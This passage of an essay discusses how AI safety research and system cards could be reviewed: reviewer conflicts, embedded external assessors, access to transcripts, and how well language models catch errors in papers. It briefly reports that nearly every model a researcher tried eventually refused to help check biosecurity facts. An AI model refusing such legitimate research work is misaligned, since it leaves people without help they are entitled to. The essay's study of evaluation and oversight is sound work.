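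Paying someone to review a system card would be relatively easy. Under the Alignment Journal's draft schedule, a reviewer would earn $100 + $20 × 150 = $3,100 for a standard review of a 150-page card. Finding one person who understands everything in it would be harder, since a card may cover biology, hacking and deception. Giving each reviewer only the chapter they know about would make more sense.

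Many suitable reviewers work for AI companies, and others depend on the companies for funding or access. The laboratory trial shows how closely connected the field is. One of its two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI companies, and each funder had a representative on the board that authorised publication. The funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, and nothing suggests that they influenced the result. A strict ban on industry ties would exclude many of the people who know how to run such a trial.

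A workable rule would bar people from reviewing their own employer's documents. Employees of rival companies could review them if they signed their reviews and a second reviewer had no ties to any AI company. The programme should also avoid giving each document a single label, because reviewers at *Rapid Reviews: COVID-19* applied such labels inconsistently. Reviewers could instead list the main claims and say how well the evidence supports each one. The company should be able to publish a reply alongside the reviews.

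Secrecy limits what such reviewers can find. They can notice that a test has no comparison group or that its conclusion claims more than the results support, but they can't see tests that the company left out. They could start by checking what is missing from the card. Gupta and colleagues cite STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, whose developers found no model report that met their criteria. Companies have good reason to withhold some biological details, but that reason hardly applies to the number of participants or how the researchers chose them.

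The reviews would usually come too late to affect a release. According to the METR post about the laboratory trial, companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its deployment. A late review is still useful if the company runs the model on its own computers, because it can strengthen the safeguards after release. If the company has let anyone download the model, it can't take back the downloaded copies.

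### Transcripts, code and models

In AI safety, the nearest equivalent to individual patient data is a full transcript of each test and the code that scored it. A study of the laboratory trial's records shows how much outsiders can learn from them. In the original data, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials for one task but only 12 completed it, which suggested that most of them had failed at the practical work.

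Rodriguez and colleagues examined participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the AI models. Many of the 56 had requested the wrong materials as well as the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate for the practical step therefore rises from 21% (12 of 56) to as much as 41% (12 of 29). The trial's main result did not change, but bad advice from the models now seems to explain more of the failures, which readers could not have learned from the published totals.

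Researchers with access to a model can rerun a test, change the wording, and see whether the result holds. Medicine has no real equivalent, because nobody can give the same patient the same infection twice. Researchers could also run their own test on the model, much as de Jong's team ran prediction models on new patients. These checks work only while the exact version is available, since a public version with extra safeguards may behave differently from the one described in the system card.

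AI companies have started to give a few outsiders this kind of access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would get access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

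In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

These arrangements are much better than what Surgisphere offered its auditors. They could reveal selective reporting, which readers of a system card can't reliably detect. They could also catch problems before a release, when a company can still change its plans. But the agreed scope could exclude the most worrying tests, and a delay could hold back a warning until the company has replaced the model. An assessor that wants its access renewed also has a reason to soften its criticism.

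A redacted report can still be useful. The assessor can't reveal what the company removed, but could say how much it removed, why, and whether the conclusion would look different with the text restored. The agreements should guarantee the assessor's right to say this, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the company removed a trade secret or an awkward result.

Full access for a few assessors would still leave most research unchecked. Researchers who post ordinary preprints could publish their transcripts and code without such an agreement, except where the transcripts contain private or dangerous information. In those cases, a trusted group could check the records and publish its findings, as SecureBio and RAND did with the laboratory trial.

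### Language models as error checkers

Only language models could plausibly review every AI safety preprint. *Rapid Reviews: COVID-19* reviewed so few preprints that even a mediocre automatic checker might have found more errors in total if it had been run on every COVID-19 preprint.

Researchers usually test these checkers by planting errors in real papers. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early example, Liu and Shah's test on computer science papers. By November 2026, Litvak had tested several leading models and two commercial tools on psychology papers in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026). *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports much worse results, from two models that were more than a year old by then.

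| Test | Errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Shah | One planted in each of 13 papers | 54% |
| *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* | 145 verified errors | 12%, or 22% when told to verify the paper |
| Litvak | 100 planted in 10 papers | 30% to 71% for each system, 93% for all combined |

Combining systems helped because they missed different errors. But Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would also accumulate when an editor runs several systems. Planted errors may not resemble real ones. *FLAWS* (2025) used language models to insert the errors in its 713 test cases, and a model might more easily spot the kind of mistake a model would invent.

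*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured false alarms by running the checkers on papers without planted errors and having a panel judge each problem the checkers flagged. For SKEPTHICAL, a purpose-built system, the panel found 2.8% of the flags on astrophysics papers and 4.0% on machine-learning papers clearly false. For single models with a structured prompt, the figure ranged from 3.4% to 22.7%.

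On machine-learning papers, 67% of flags about mathematics were false, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. That error rate is a problem for an alignment journal that specialises in theory. The models in the test included GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since replaced, so newer models may already do better.

An automated checker can raise too many flags even when most are accurate. SKEPTHICAL raised 106 on 15 astrophysics papers, or about seven per paper. Suppose an editor runs a similar checker on 100 papers, ten of which contain a serious error, and it finds seven of the ten. The editor gets roughly 700 flags, of which 28 are clearly false if the rate is 4%. But only about one flag in 100 points to a serious error, and somebody has to find it among complaints about unclear captions and missing references. Ranking the flags by importance would save more time than slightly reducing the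 number of false alarms.

AI reviewers are also weak at noticing missing information. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all places where he had deleted something from a paper. System cards are also most likely to mislead by leaving something out, such as a failed test or the number of attempts. A checklist such as STREAM might help, because the model would have to look for each item in turn, but it would not reveal a test the company never mentioned.

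Biology has an extra obstacle, because AI models may refuse to help with the review. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, describes using a group of Claude agents to check the facts in his review of biosecurity research. This worked well at first, but nearly every model he tried eventually refused to work on the subject, and he went back to checking by hand. A review of novice trials would probably have the same trouble unless AI companies gave approved researchers models with fewer restrictions.

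For now, these tools are most useful to authors, who know their papers well enough to dismiss false alarms quickly and can fix real errors before anyone relies on them. Publishing unchecked flags beside every preprint would be much riskier, because readers could not easily tell which flags were right.

### Whether formal review is worth the wait

Some researchers prefer quick publication and informal criticism to formal review. The forum commenter whose physics reviewers had found only a typo doubted that reviewers add much. Review also delays publication, which is a stronger objection in AI safety than in most fields. If Hong and colleagues had kept their results private for another 178 days, the median wait for a COVID-19 preprint to reach a journal, the paper would have come out in August 2026, a year after the trial ended. METR publishes some of its work as notes and warns that they are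 unpolished and have had less review than its other research.

The later study of the trial's records, which appeared on a newsletter site, also supports the sceptics. It used the transcripts and notebooks, which revealed the problem. A journal reviewer with only the manuscript would probably have missed it.

But the sceptics' argument about delay applies only when authors wait for review before making their work public. The Alignment Journal requires a preprint in most cases, so other researchers can read the work during review. Informal criticism can be slow too. The study of the trial's records came out almost nine months after the preprint, and most COVID-19 preprints never received a public comment.

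Review before publication is easiest to justify when a mistake would be hard to undo. A company about to release a model for anyone to download should wait for outside experts to check its safety tests, even if that takes weeks. A researcher with an interesting result about last year's models can post it right away and have it reviewed afterward.
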